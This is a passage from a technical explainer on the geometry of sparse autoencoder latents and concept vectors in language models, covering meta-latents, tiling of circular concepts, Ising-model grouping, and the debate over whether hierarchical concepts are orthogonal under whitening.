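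The direction of the "Albert Einstein" latent broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These categories overlap without nesting. Some scientists are German, for example, but neither group contains the other. The "rugby" latent broke down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, and the "Android" latent into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

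To check the labels, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent from five. The model was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. A trained dictionary would do somewhat better even on random data, but chance can't account for most of the 55%. The unexplained 45% also matters, because the Einstein latent may have a part that isn't a combination of shared parts.

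Many of the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. The meta-latents are therefore close to cross-width parents, except that each child has several. Siblings in a tree would share the meta-latent for their parent, whereas a latent in a grid shares one meta-latent with the others in its row and a different one with the others in its column.

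Meta-latents aren't necessarily the smallest parts. The meta-autoencoder has its own sparsity limit, so its meta-latents could also be combinations of smaller parts.

### When combinations are cheaper

In the color-and-shape experiments of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, the model had only two dimensions. The two colors were at opposite ends of one axis, the two shapes were at opposite ends of the other, and the learned color-shape pairs lay on the diagonals.

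We can work out when a dictionary of pairs has a lower L1 penalty than one with a latent for each concept. Suppose every concept has strength 1. As with absorption, an input with two concepts costs 2 with separate latents and √2 with a combined one. An input with one concept costs 1 with a latent for that concept. With pair latents it costs √2, because the two neighboring diagonals must each fire at 0.71. If a share q of the inputs contain just one concept, the average costs are

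concept latents: 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q

pair latents: √2

Concept latents therefore have a lower penalty than pairs once q exceeds 0.59, and this threshold is lower if the strengths vary. But some of the trained autoencoders learned pairs when q was 0.75. They also learned pairs more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently, even though pairs then reduce the penalty less. So the penalty alone doesn't explain what they learned, and training seems to get stuck on pairs at least some of the time.

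Each pair becomes rarer as the sets grow, so the researchers expected autoencoders to return to the individual concepts, except perhaps where two concepts nearly always appear together. A name like Einstein would be such an exception, because "scientist" and "German" both apply whenever it appears.

### Penalizing shared parts

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used a meta-autoencoder to discourage combinations during training. The main autoencoder trains for ten steps, then the meta-autoencoder trains for five steps on its current decoder directions, and so on. Each latent in the main autoencoder incurs a penalty proportional to

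exp(−e/σ²)

where e is the squared error of the meta-autoencoder's reconstruction of its direction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as e grows. The penalty is near its maximum when shared parts reproduce the direction well, so training pushes latents away from directions that are easy to build from a few common parts.

In an autoencoder with 20,480 latents for GPT-2 large, the best setting lowered the average absolute phi coefficient between latents by 7.5%, from 0.00227, and raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. Four other ordinary autoencoders averaged 0.00215, and if Levinson measured them in the same way, the drop relative to them is only about 2%. The average covers about 209 million pairs, nearly all unrelated, so it is a poor measure of co-occurrence between siblings. The strongest penalty increased co-occurrence.

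In one example, an ordinary latent for "too" fired on both of the word's senses. The new training produced one latent for "excessively", as in "too hot", and one for "also", as in "me too". Their phi coefficients with the old latent were 0.71 and 0.80. If two rarely firing latents never fire together, the squares of their phi coefficients with a third latent can't add up to much more than 1. Here they add up to 1.14, so the two new latents must fire together on at least 14% or so of the old latent's tokens. For "let", which split into suggestion ("let's go"), transition ("let me now turn to") and permission, the squares add up to 0.90, so it's possible that no two of the three new latents ever fire together.

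In both examples, a penalty meant to discourage combinations produced narrower latents. These latents may be more basic units, as Levinson argues, or combinations of a word and a sense that the meta-dictionary was too small to represent.

### Tiling a circle

Some concepts have a range of values, which a model may represent along a curve or surface (often called a manifold). Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity and plotted its activations. Temperatures and ages ran along a line, days of the week around a circle, and years along a helix. Moving an activation along the temperature curve smoothly changed the words the model produced.

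A sparse autoencoder can cover a curve with latents that each respond to a short stretch of it. This is called tiling. Take a circle of radius 1 and n decoder directions spaced evenly around it, with an angle θ = 360°/n between neighbors. The autoencoder can reconstruct any point exactly from the two directions on either side. If the point is at angle φ from one of them, the two activations add up to

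cos(θ/2 − φ) / cos(θ/2)

The L1 penalty is 1 at a decoder direction and highest halfway between two neighbouring ones. Its average around the circle is tan(θ/2)/(θ/2), where θ is the angle between neighbours in radians. That is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Four latents are enough for perfect reconstruction, but adding more keeps lowering the penalty, by less each time. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on a circle, the loss likewise fell slightly as latents were added, and it levelled off only after dozens.

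The cosine between neighboring latents is 0 in a dictionary of four, 0.71 in one of eight and 0.97 in one of 24, so a search for similar directions would find a tight family in the widest dictionary. However, no latent in that family is a parent. Each latent fires on the gaps to its left and right and shares each gap with the neighbor on that side, so half of its firings coincide with each neighbor's, and it never fires with any other latent.

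### What tiling does to the rest of the dictionary

Latents that tile a common concept are not available for rarer ones. To estimate the effect, Michaud and colleagues modeled training as dividing N latents among concepts. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a concept with n latents falls as n^−β.

If β is larger than α, tiling soon stops paying, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, latents pile up on the common concepts, and the number found grows only as

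N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents would represent five times as many concepts. In one simulation, latents could tile only the most common concept, and every other concept needed a single latent. If β was small enough, an autoencoder with 100 million latents represented just 3 million concepts.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shapes of the concepts. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on spheres of fixed radius in six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2d latents in d dimensions, one for each direction along each axis. They consider a varying radius more realistic because concepts vary in strength.

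The encoder is a likely reason for the difference. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. A ReLU latent needs a negative bias to fire on only a narrow arc, and with a fixed bias, that arc widens as the activation vector gets longer. A TopK encoder without biases ranks latents in the same order regardless of the vector's length, so it may not have this problem.

Nearest-neighbor cosines in real dictionaries give mixed evidence. An autoencoder for the image model Inception-v1 had a meaningful fraction of latents with a nearly parallel neighbor, unlike the Gemma Scope autoencoders. But some of these latents may be duplicates of each other, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

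### Why the number of directions can explode

For concepts with more dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a lower bound on the number of directions. Suppose a concept varies in d dimensions at a fixed strength t, and its values fill at least a small patch of the sphere of that radius. If the autoencoder can use at most k latents at a time on the concept, with k less than d, then keeping every error below ε takes at least

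C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C doesn't depend on ε. The case k = 1 shows why. One direction works only for points within an angle of about ε/t. The share of the sphere that close to it shrinks as (ε/t)^(d−1), so the number of directions has to grow as the inverse.

With one latent active at a time, cutting the error tenfold therefore multiplies the bound by 10 for a two-dimensional concept and by 1,000 for a four-dimensional one. With two active at a time, the factor for a four-dimensional concept is only 10. Once k reaches d, the bound no longer applies, because d perpendicular directions can represent every value.

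An L1 penalty favors extra directions even then. Dalili and Mahdavi halve the squared error in their loss, so the penalty lowers each activation by λ. If a two-dimensional concept has one latent along each axis, a point (x, y) with both coordinates above λ is reconstructed as (x − λ, y − λ), which leaves an error of (λ, λ). The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 has a dot product of √2 λ with that error. A small activation a on a diagonal latent therefore reduces the error term by about √2 λa and adds only λa to the penalty. In d dimensions, the reduction is about √d λa. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that, for a small enough λ and values spread evenly over the sphere, adding any new direction within the concept's subspace lowers the average loss, unless it lies along an existing axis.

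The proof doesn't cover TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty. Yet in Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments, TopK autoencoders also tiled a circle, a sphere and a helix. The lower bound doesn't explain this tiling either, because four latents could fire on each input, which is enough for a concept with two or three dimensions.

In another test with artificial data, tightening the limit on how many latents could fire affected larger concepts, as expected. When 64 latents could fire on each input, about 32 made up most of a 16-dimensional concept's representation. When only 32 could fire, that number rose to 647 and reconstruction got worse. For four-dimensional concepts, it stayed near 8. Both 32 and 8 are twice the concept's dimension (2d), as in the experiments with a varying radius.

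Real dictionaries show weaker signs of redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped latents with similar decoder directions and counted the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance within each group. The typical group had 1.67 times as many latents as dimensions in an autoencoder for Mistral-7B, and 2.18 times as many in one for GPT-2. But a tree can also give a ratio above 1. For example, six siblings with orthogonal child-specific parts vary equally in five dimensions. Four of those dimensions explain 80% of the variance, so the ratio is 1.5, only slightly below the Mistral result.

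In one type of sparse autoencoder, each unit is a group of six directions that switch on together. In GPT-2, the activations within one group could be used to identify the member of a family, such as which weekday, with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for up to six latents from the best ordinary autoencoder. The grouped autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations slightly less well.

### Finding groups from firing patterns

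Cosines can miss a tiled curve, because latents for distant stretches of it may have nothing in common. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped latents by their firing alone. They recorded each latent as s = 1 if it fired and s = −1 if it didn't, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The second sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together when the state of every other latent is held fixed, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

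Holding the others fixed can reverse the result. With only two latents, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln(n₁₁n₀₀ / n₁₀n₀₁)

where n₁₁ counts the tokens on which both fire, n₀₀ those on which neither does, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ those on which just one does. In the invented animal family, the dog and cat latents fired on 300 and 200 of a million tokens and shared two, which gives J = 0.88. They seem to attract each other, because both fire in text about animals. Now count only the 1,000 tokens on which the animal latent fires, and suppose these include both shared tokens. The coupling becomes −0.99. Given that a token is about an animal, the two latents exclude each other.

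Bhalla and colleagues then clustered the latents by the magnitude of their couplings, so latents that strongly exclude each other end up in the same group. The signs of the couplings indicate how the group represents its concept. In what they call capture, a few latents fire together for every value of the concept, and the couplings are positive. In shattering, each latent fires for its own range of values, and the couplings are negative. In dilution, many latents fire for partly overlapping ranges, and the signs are mixed.

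On artificial data, TopK autoencoders went from shattering to capture to dilution as more latents were allowed to fire. All five autoencoder designs tested on Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution, using many more latents for a concept than the concept had dimensions. Goodfire's own summary of the study, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives temperature as an example. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are right, but a reader couldn't learn from either one that the model represents temperature as a scale.

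The researchers compared five ways of measuring similarity on nine latents, three each for colors, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simple conditional firing rate, which is similar to activation coverage, separated the groups best. Decoder cosines and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test was small, its latents were hand-picked, and it doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra work. Applied to a whole dictionary, though, the method recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

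Siblings in a tree can also have strongly negative couplings, so the method may group them just as it groups the tiles of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues check whether a group's activity is concentrated in a few dimensions. This should help distinguish the two cases, since a circle spans two dimensions no matter how many latents tile it, while siblings with orthogonal child-specific parts span almost as many dimensions as there are siblings.

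### What each arrangement predicts

The predictions below assume that all parts are orthogonal and equally strong, that children in the tree have fully absorbed their parent, and that the tiles are evenly spaced on a circle centered on zero.

| | Tree | Grid of tokens and contexts | Tiled circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine between two members | 0.5 for every pair of siblings | 0.5 if they share a token or context, otherwise 0 | Falls steadily with distance, to −1 for opposite tiles |
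| Members that fire together | Few, in no particular order | None with different tokens; some with the same token if contexts overlap | Neighbors, on about half of each one's firings |
| Broader latents in a narrower dictionary | One parent | Two parents, neither nested in the other | Tiles with wider arcs, which may split a narrow tile between them |

Co-occurrence can't distinguish a curve from a tree when the values on the curve exclude each other. A token that names a day names only one, so the latents for Monday and Tuesday may never fire together, whether the days form a tree or a circle. Telling the two apart then requires the cosines between latents. On a circle, Monday should be closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, while in a simple tree it should be equally close to both.

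Real families can also mix these arrangements. Along the helix of years in Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Together they form a grid of digits and decades laid out along a curve.

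## The theory that hierarchical concepts are orthogonal

If a language model represents "animal" and "mammal" as vectors, the mammal vector should be the animal vector plus a vector orthogonal to it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) derived this in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* from how a model computes next-token probabilities, without using an autoencoder, and tested it on more than 900 concepts. Critics then found much the same pattern in nonsense categories. Their results undermine several of the tests, but not all of them, and don't affect the proof.

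### From next-token prediction to concept vectors

The last step of a language model is a short calculation. The earlier layers have turned the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x). Every token y in the vocabulary has its own unembedding vector γ(y), with the same number of coordinates, and the probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)) over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary. This formula is known as softmax. In the ratio of two probabilities Z(x) cancels, which leaves

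log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

Adding a vector v to the context vector changes these log odds by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text was, so we can work out the effect of v on any pair of words from the unembedding vectors alone.

Park and colleagues associate each concept with the set of tokens that have it. The set for "animal" includes "dog" and "sparrow". One concept lies below another in the hierarchy if its set is a subset of the other's.

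A vector represents a concept if adding it to any context vector makes the concept more probable without affecting other concepts. For "animal", those other concepts include anything that can vary independently of it, such as whether the next word is English or French, and every distinction within the category, such as mammal versus bird. A vector that also made mammals more likely relative to birds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

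### The causal inner product

Whether two such vectors are orthogonal depends on how we measure angles, and training doesn't determine that. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix, and every context vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves every dot product between them unchanged. The model's predictions therefore stay the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors can change. For example, suppose two differences between unembedding vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, the differences become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

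The 2023 paper's solution was to use a causal inner product, under which every pair of concepts that can vary independently has orthogonal vectors. For example, the directions for language and gender should be orthogonal, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The directions for English-to-French and English-to-Russian needn't be orthogonal, because those two concepts can't vary independently.

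To find one, Park and colleagues assumed that such concepts are also statistically independent across the vocabulary, with every token counted once. For example, learning that a random token is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If a causal inner product exists, this assumption leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. We get the same angles by whitening the vectors,

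g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

and then using the ordinary dot product. After whitening, the tokens have a variance of 1 along every axis. From here on, dot products and cosines between concept vectors refer to the whitened space unless stated otherwise.

Other formulas also satisfy the orthogonality conditions. In d dimensions, the conditions leave d numbers free, which set the relative scales of the independent concepts. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing these numbers, and whitening corresponds to the simplest choice. Changing the scales keeps the independent concepts orthogonal to each other but affects the cosines between mixtures of them, as in the stretching example.

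A causal inner product also lets us use the same vector for the direction from "king" to "queen" and the direction we would add to a context vector to make the next word female. In the original coordinates, these two directions can differ.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), an autoencoder trained on an unwhitened unembedding matrix didn't learn features with any coherent meaning, which is some independent evidence that whitening matters. But whitening may be too simple. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) measures the distance between two context vectors by how much the model's predictions differ, which gives a non-Euclidean geometry. When a context vector changes by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted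 by the token probabilities in that context. Whitening weights all tokens equally, so it matches this geometry only where every token is equally likely.

### Why a concept gets a length

So far the definition fixes only a direction, because if adding v promotes animals and nothing else, adding 2v does too. The requirement about distinctions within a category also lets us define a length. Adding the animal vector must not change the odds of "dog" against "cat", so by the log-odds formula the two words have the same dot product with the animal direction, as does every other animal word. By the same argument, all non-animal words have the same dot product with that direction, which is zero with a suitable choice of origin.

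Every animal word therefore has the same projection onto the animal direction. Park and colleagues take that shared projection as the concept's vector. If we call it a, then

a·g(y) = ‖a‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

They don't expect a trained model to satisfy this exactly. Animal words should be spread around ‖a‖² and other words around zero, with a gap between them that is large compared with the spread.

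### The orthogonality results

With lengths as well as directions, we can subtract one concept vector from another. Let o, p, a, m and b be the vectors for organism, plant, animal, mammal and bird. Park and colleagues proved four results:

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The parent is orthogonal to child minus parent | a·(m − a) = 0 |
| The parent is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children | a·(m − b) = 0 |
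| The difference between two parents is orthogonal to the difference between two children of one of them | (a − p)·(m − b) = 0 |
| Parent minus grandparent is orthogonal to child minus parent | (a − o)·(m − a) = 0 |

None of these makes the child orthogonal to its parent. Rearranging the first gives a·m = ‖a‖², which is positive, so the cosine between parent and child is

‖a‖² / (‖a‖ ‖m‖) = ‖a‖ / ‖m‖

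In this theory, if m is the child's vector and a is its parent's, only the child-specific part, m − a, is orthogonal to a. The angle between m and a depends on how much longer m is than a, and the theory doesn't fix that ratio.

For example, let a = (1, 0, 0), m = (1, 1, 0) and b = (1, 0, 1). Then m − a = (0, 1, 0) and m − b = (0, 1, −1), which are both orthogonal to a. The animal vector a has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its children, m and b, and the children have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The four words below have the dot products with a, m and b that the theory requires.

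| Word | Whitened vector | Dot product with a | with m | with b | with m − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| sparrow | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| lizard | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| car | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the vector a to a context vector raises the log odds of each animal word against "car" by 1 without changing the odds among the three animals. Adding m − a raises the log odds of "dog" against "car" by 1 and lowers those of "sparrow" and "lizard" by 1, so it moves probability from other animals to mammals.

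The proof of the first result generalizes that last column. The vector m − a separates mammals from other animals and does not affect words outside "animal", so it represents a distinction within that category. Adding a must not change this distinction. The direction that changes a distinction is also the direction in which its words differ, so a must be orthogonal to m − a.

The last step needs the causal inner product. Suppose the only animal words are one mammal at (1, 1) and one bird at (1, −2), with every other word at the origin. The animal vector a is then (1, 0). The mammal vector m has to be orthogonal to the bird word, which makes it (1.2, 0.6). All the dot products between words and concepts are correct, but a·(m − a) is 0.2 instead of zero. Without changing the predictions, we can change coordinates so that the bird word is at (1, −1) and the mammal word stays at (1, 1). The mammal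 vector then becomes (1, 1), and a·(m − a) is zero.

The second result follows from the first, because a·m and a·b both equal ‖a‖². For the third, mammals and birds are both non-plants, so the plant vector must leave the odds between them alone, just as the animal vector does. The fourth uses Pythagoras. By the first result,

‖a − o‖² = ‖a‖² − ‖o‖² and ‖m − a‖² = ‖m‖² − ‖a‖²

These add up to ‖m‖² − ‖o‖², which is ‖m − o‖², so the two differences are the short sides of a right-angled triangle.

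### Categories as polytopes

A category with several mutually exclusive values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, has one vector for each value. Park and colleagues represent the category as the polytope with these vectors as its corners. If the model can assign any set of probabilities to the values, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. The vectors for three values couldn't lie on a single line, because any step along the line that made one value more likely would also change the odds between the other two.

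These simplices don't have to be regular, so the theory doesn't determine the angles between siblings' child-specific parts. In the cone model, those parts could be orthogonal or spread as far apart as possible.

In a hierarchy, the polytopes lie at right angles to one another. The line from plant to animal is orthogonal to the tetrahedron of animal classes, which is orthogonal to the triangle formed by dog, tiger and elephant. This arrangement needs relatively few dimensions. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), which does assume regular simplices, gives a minimum of L + b − 1 dimensions for a hierarchy of depth L with b children per parent. WordNet, a large database of English words, has a depth of 14 and at most 25 children per parent, so the minimum is 38, compared with the 768 dimensions of the image-and-text embeddings in that study.

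### The WordNet test

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. For each set, Park and colleagues listed all the words in it and in the sets below it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They kept the sets with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Their main model was Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. It is a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, which many autoencoder studies use.

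To estimate a concept's vector, they needed a direction along which its words are far from zero but close to each other. They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups of points. If μ is the mean of the concept's whitened word vectors and Σ is their covariance, the direction is

u = Σ⁻¹μ, scaled to length 1

and the concept's vector is (u·μ)u. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction away from axes along which the words differ. (Most lists have far fewer words than there are dimensions, so in practice they used a regularized estimate of Σ.) The plain mean μ gave more scattered projections.

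They first tested whether the vectors exist by estimating each one from 70% of its words and projecting the other 30% onto it. The theory predicts a scaled projection of 1 for words that have the concept and 0 for the rest. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that the words for "mammal" were paired with arbitrary vectors. The held-out words then averaged about 0.

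Another test added a contrast between two parent concepts to a context vector. A step of length 1 from plant to animal raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by −0.06. For a step from fluid to solid, the change was 9.83 for the parents and 0.38 for two child categories, crystal and food.

These averages overstate how well the theory's prediction holds. The theory predicts no change for any pair of one mammal word and one reptile word, but the change in log odds had a standard deviation of 1.22 across pairs, enough to multiply or divide the odds by more than three. After whitening, a step of length 1 in a random direction would change the log odds of a random pair of words by about √2, or 1.41. The plant-to-animal step is therefore only slightly more neutral between mammals and reptiles than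 a step in a random direction would be.

Comparing siblings gave clearer results. The vectors for siblings such as mammal and bird should be similar because both contain the animal vector. The cosines between concept vectors did follow the distances in WordNet's hierarchy. After shuffling, parents and children were still similar because their word lists overlap, but siblings were nearly orthogonal.

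The central test measured the cosine between each parent and its child-specific part, which was close to zero across the noun hierarchy. The cosine between successive steps down the hierarchy, as in the fourth result, was also close to zero. Without whitening, the parent–child cosine was clearly different from zero. The verb hierarchy and a second model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave similar results to the nouns in Gemma-2B.

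Park and colleagues also replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. This may seem surprising, since unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. But suppose the child c and the random parent q are exactly orthogonal and have the same length. The cosine between q and c − q is then

(q·c − ‖q‖²) / (‖q‖ ‖c − q‖) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

So unrelated vectors fail the test by a wide margin. A child passes only if its vector contains the parent's vector at full strength.

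### Nonsense categories show the same pattern

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that the reported geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. They ran Park and colleagues' code on two new sets of word lists. One set covered six emotions, and the other had five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly".

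The plots for both sets looked much like those for animals. Joy words lay around zero on the sadness axis, although Golechha and colleagues had expected opposites to have negative values. The nonsense categories also appeared orthogonal and formed simplices. The animal categories did too after the researchers replaced the model's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one.

They attribute this to whitening and to the large number of dimensions. Their example is a model with six dimensions and six tokens, which we can call A to F. Whitening (leaving out the centering) makes the six unembedding vectors orthogonal and equally long, so we can write them as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. In an invented hierarchy, tokens A, B and C are "bleggs", and D, E and F are "rubes". Among the bleggs, A is a "lant", B is a "nant" and C is a "blip".

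The lant and nant vectors are simply the vectors of A and B. For bleggs, Golechha and colleagues use the sum of A, B and C. This satisfies the second orthogonality result:

blegg·(lant − nant) = 1 − 1 = 0

The third also holds, because rubes have nothing in common with lants or nants. The first needs a correction that they leave out, because with the plain sum, blegg·(lant − blegg) is 1 − 3 = −2. Under Park and colleagues' rule for lengths, the blegg vector is the average of the three tokens, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and then

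blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 3 × (1/9) = 0

Their conclusion still holds with that correction. The invented hierarchy has the predicted geometry even though its categories are meaningless, and any other full-rank unembedding matrix would have produced the same result.

Whitening makes the variance of Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors the same along every axis, which brings them closer to random directions. It can't make them all orthogonal, because the model has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, but the typical cosine between random directions in n dimensions is only 1/√n, or 0.022 here. Invented hierarchies should therefore satisfy the orthogonality results too, with cosines within a few hundredths of zero. Golechha and colleagues conclude that a measured cosine would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√n to count as evidence.

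Simplices are even easier to get, because nearly any set of category vectors forms one if there are enough dimensions. Three random points, for example, almost never lie on one line, and four almost never lie in one plane.

### The reply and the shuffled controls

In a comment on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines. The second version of the paper added the random parents and the shuffled vectors.

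Park also pointed out that the critics had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. Estimating one from the same word lists gave a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and sadness − joy. If joy were a child of sadness, the second cosine should be zero, so this pair doesn't show the hierarchical pattern. The small positive cosine between opposites is also consistent with the theory, because both vectors should contain the vector for "emotion".

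In a later exchange, Park's group argued that some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The critics were still concerned that steering a model away from sadness wouldn't steer it towards joy. Under the theory, the vector for steering from sadness to joy is joy − sadness.

The shuffled controls address the objection most directly. When Park and colleagues used the complete word lists, shuffled vectors passed the parent–child test about as well as real ones. They show why with a short calculation. Suppose the child's list has N₁ words, the parent's has N₂ words including all of the child's, and every word vector is orthogonal to the others and has squared length d. If each concept's vector is the mean of its words, then

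child·parent = N₁d / (N₁N₂) = d/N₂ = ‖parent‖²

and the child-specific part is orthogonal to the parent whatever the words mean. The bleggs are a case of this, with N₁ = 1 and N₂ = 3.

To break the nesting, they drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept. Real vectors still gave cosines near zero, but the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2. A calculation with means gives a similar figure. The parent's sample now contains only about 70% of the child's sampled words, so the dot product falls to 0.7‖parent‖². If the parent has R times as many words as the child, the cosine becomes

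−0.3 / √(R − 0.4)

which is −0.24 when R is 2 and −0.19 when R is 3. Real vectors avoid this drop because a mammal word that is missing from the animal sample still has about the right projection onto the animal vector. The held-out test measures the same property.

### What the objection changes

Some of the original evidence now gives the theory little support. A reader of the critique noted that the mammal words in the plots of animal words had helped set both axes, so any list of words used this way would have landed in the upper right corner. The simplices and the orthogonality found with complete word lists are also close to automatic.

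The held-out projections, the sibling cosines and the split-sample orthogonality are stronger evidence, because shuffled vectors don't reproduce any of the three. Real simplices may also be larger than random ones. Another reader repeated the critics' plot with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and again got simplices, but the words were closer to the center than the animal words were.

The derivation is unaffected because it is conditional. The four results follow if a parent and a child both have vectors that meet the definition and a causal inner product exists. Park and colleagues define a hierarchy by nested word lists, so a list of random words and a subset of it also form a hierarchy, and their vectors would have to be orthogonal in the same way if they existed. Unlike a nonsense category, "animal" has a vector that also picks out animal words that weren't used to estimate it.

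That difference may come more from the statistics of text than from anything special about language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds the same parent–child orthogonality in embeddings built only from word co-occurrence.

### Beyond the last layer

The derivation relies on softmax, so it covers only the final layer, and Park and colleagues describe the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. Their method also requires each member of a concept to be a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes "Babe Ruth" as a member of "baseball player". Both limits matter for split families, because researchers usually train autoencoders on inner layers, where a latent can respond to a phrase or a topic.

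Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, applied Park and colleagues' estimator to inner-layer activations, using short texts about each concept. The concepts were mathematical structures such as groups, rings and metric spaces, whose definitions determine which are special cases of others. The theory requires the child-specific parts of the vectors to be orthogonal to the parent vectors, but they were not.

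The study differs from the WordNet test in its layers, its multi-token names and its use of whole texts, and we can't tell which of these explains the different result. A probe trained on the models' activations could still predict whether an object was an instance of a given structure. The models therefore represent a closely related kind of hierarchy that these concept vectors don't capture.

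## Where hierarchical geometry comes from

Much of the geometry that Park and colleagues found can arise from how often words appear near each other in text. A calculation based only on these counts puts broad distinctions, such as plants against animals, along the main axes of the word vectors and finer distinctions along later axes. It also makes the child-specific part of a concept's vector nearly orthogonal to its parent's vector. In the middle layers of language models, where researchers train most autoencoders, a linear map can often recover a concept's parent, but this doesn't show that the same orthogonality holds there.

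### From word counts to word vectors

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it. Earlier work had shown that these vectors come, approximately, from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with one row and one column per word. The entry for words i and j is

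M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

Here P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other, and P(i)P(j) is how often they would do so by chance, given how common each word is. The entry is zero when these are equal and always lies between −2 and 2.

"Near" means within 16 words, whereas latents co-occur only when they fire on the same token. So "bird" and "fish" can appear in the same passage even if a latent for birds and a latent for fish never fire together.

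Nava and Wyart assume that M depends only on the distance between two words in WordNet, counted in steps up and down the hierarchy. In a small tree of organisms, "bird" is one step from "animal", two from "fish" and four from "tree". On English Wikipedia, the average of M fell roughly exponentially with the distance d:

M ≈ 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

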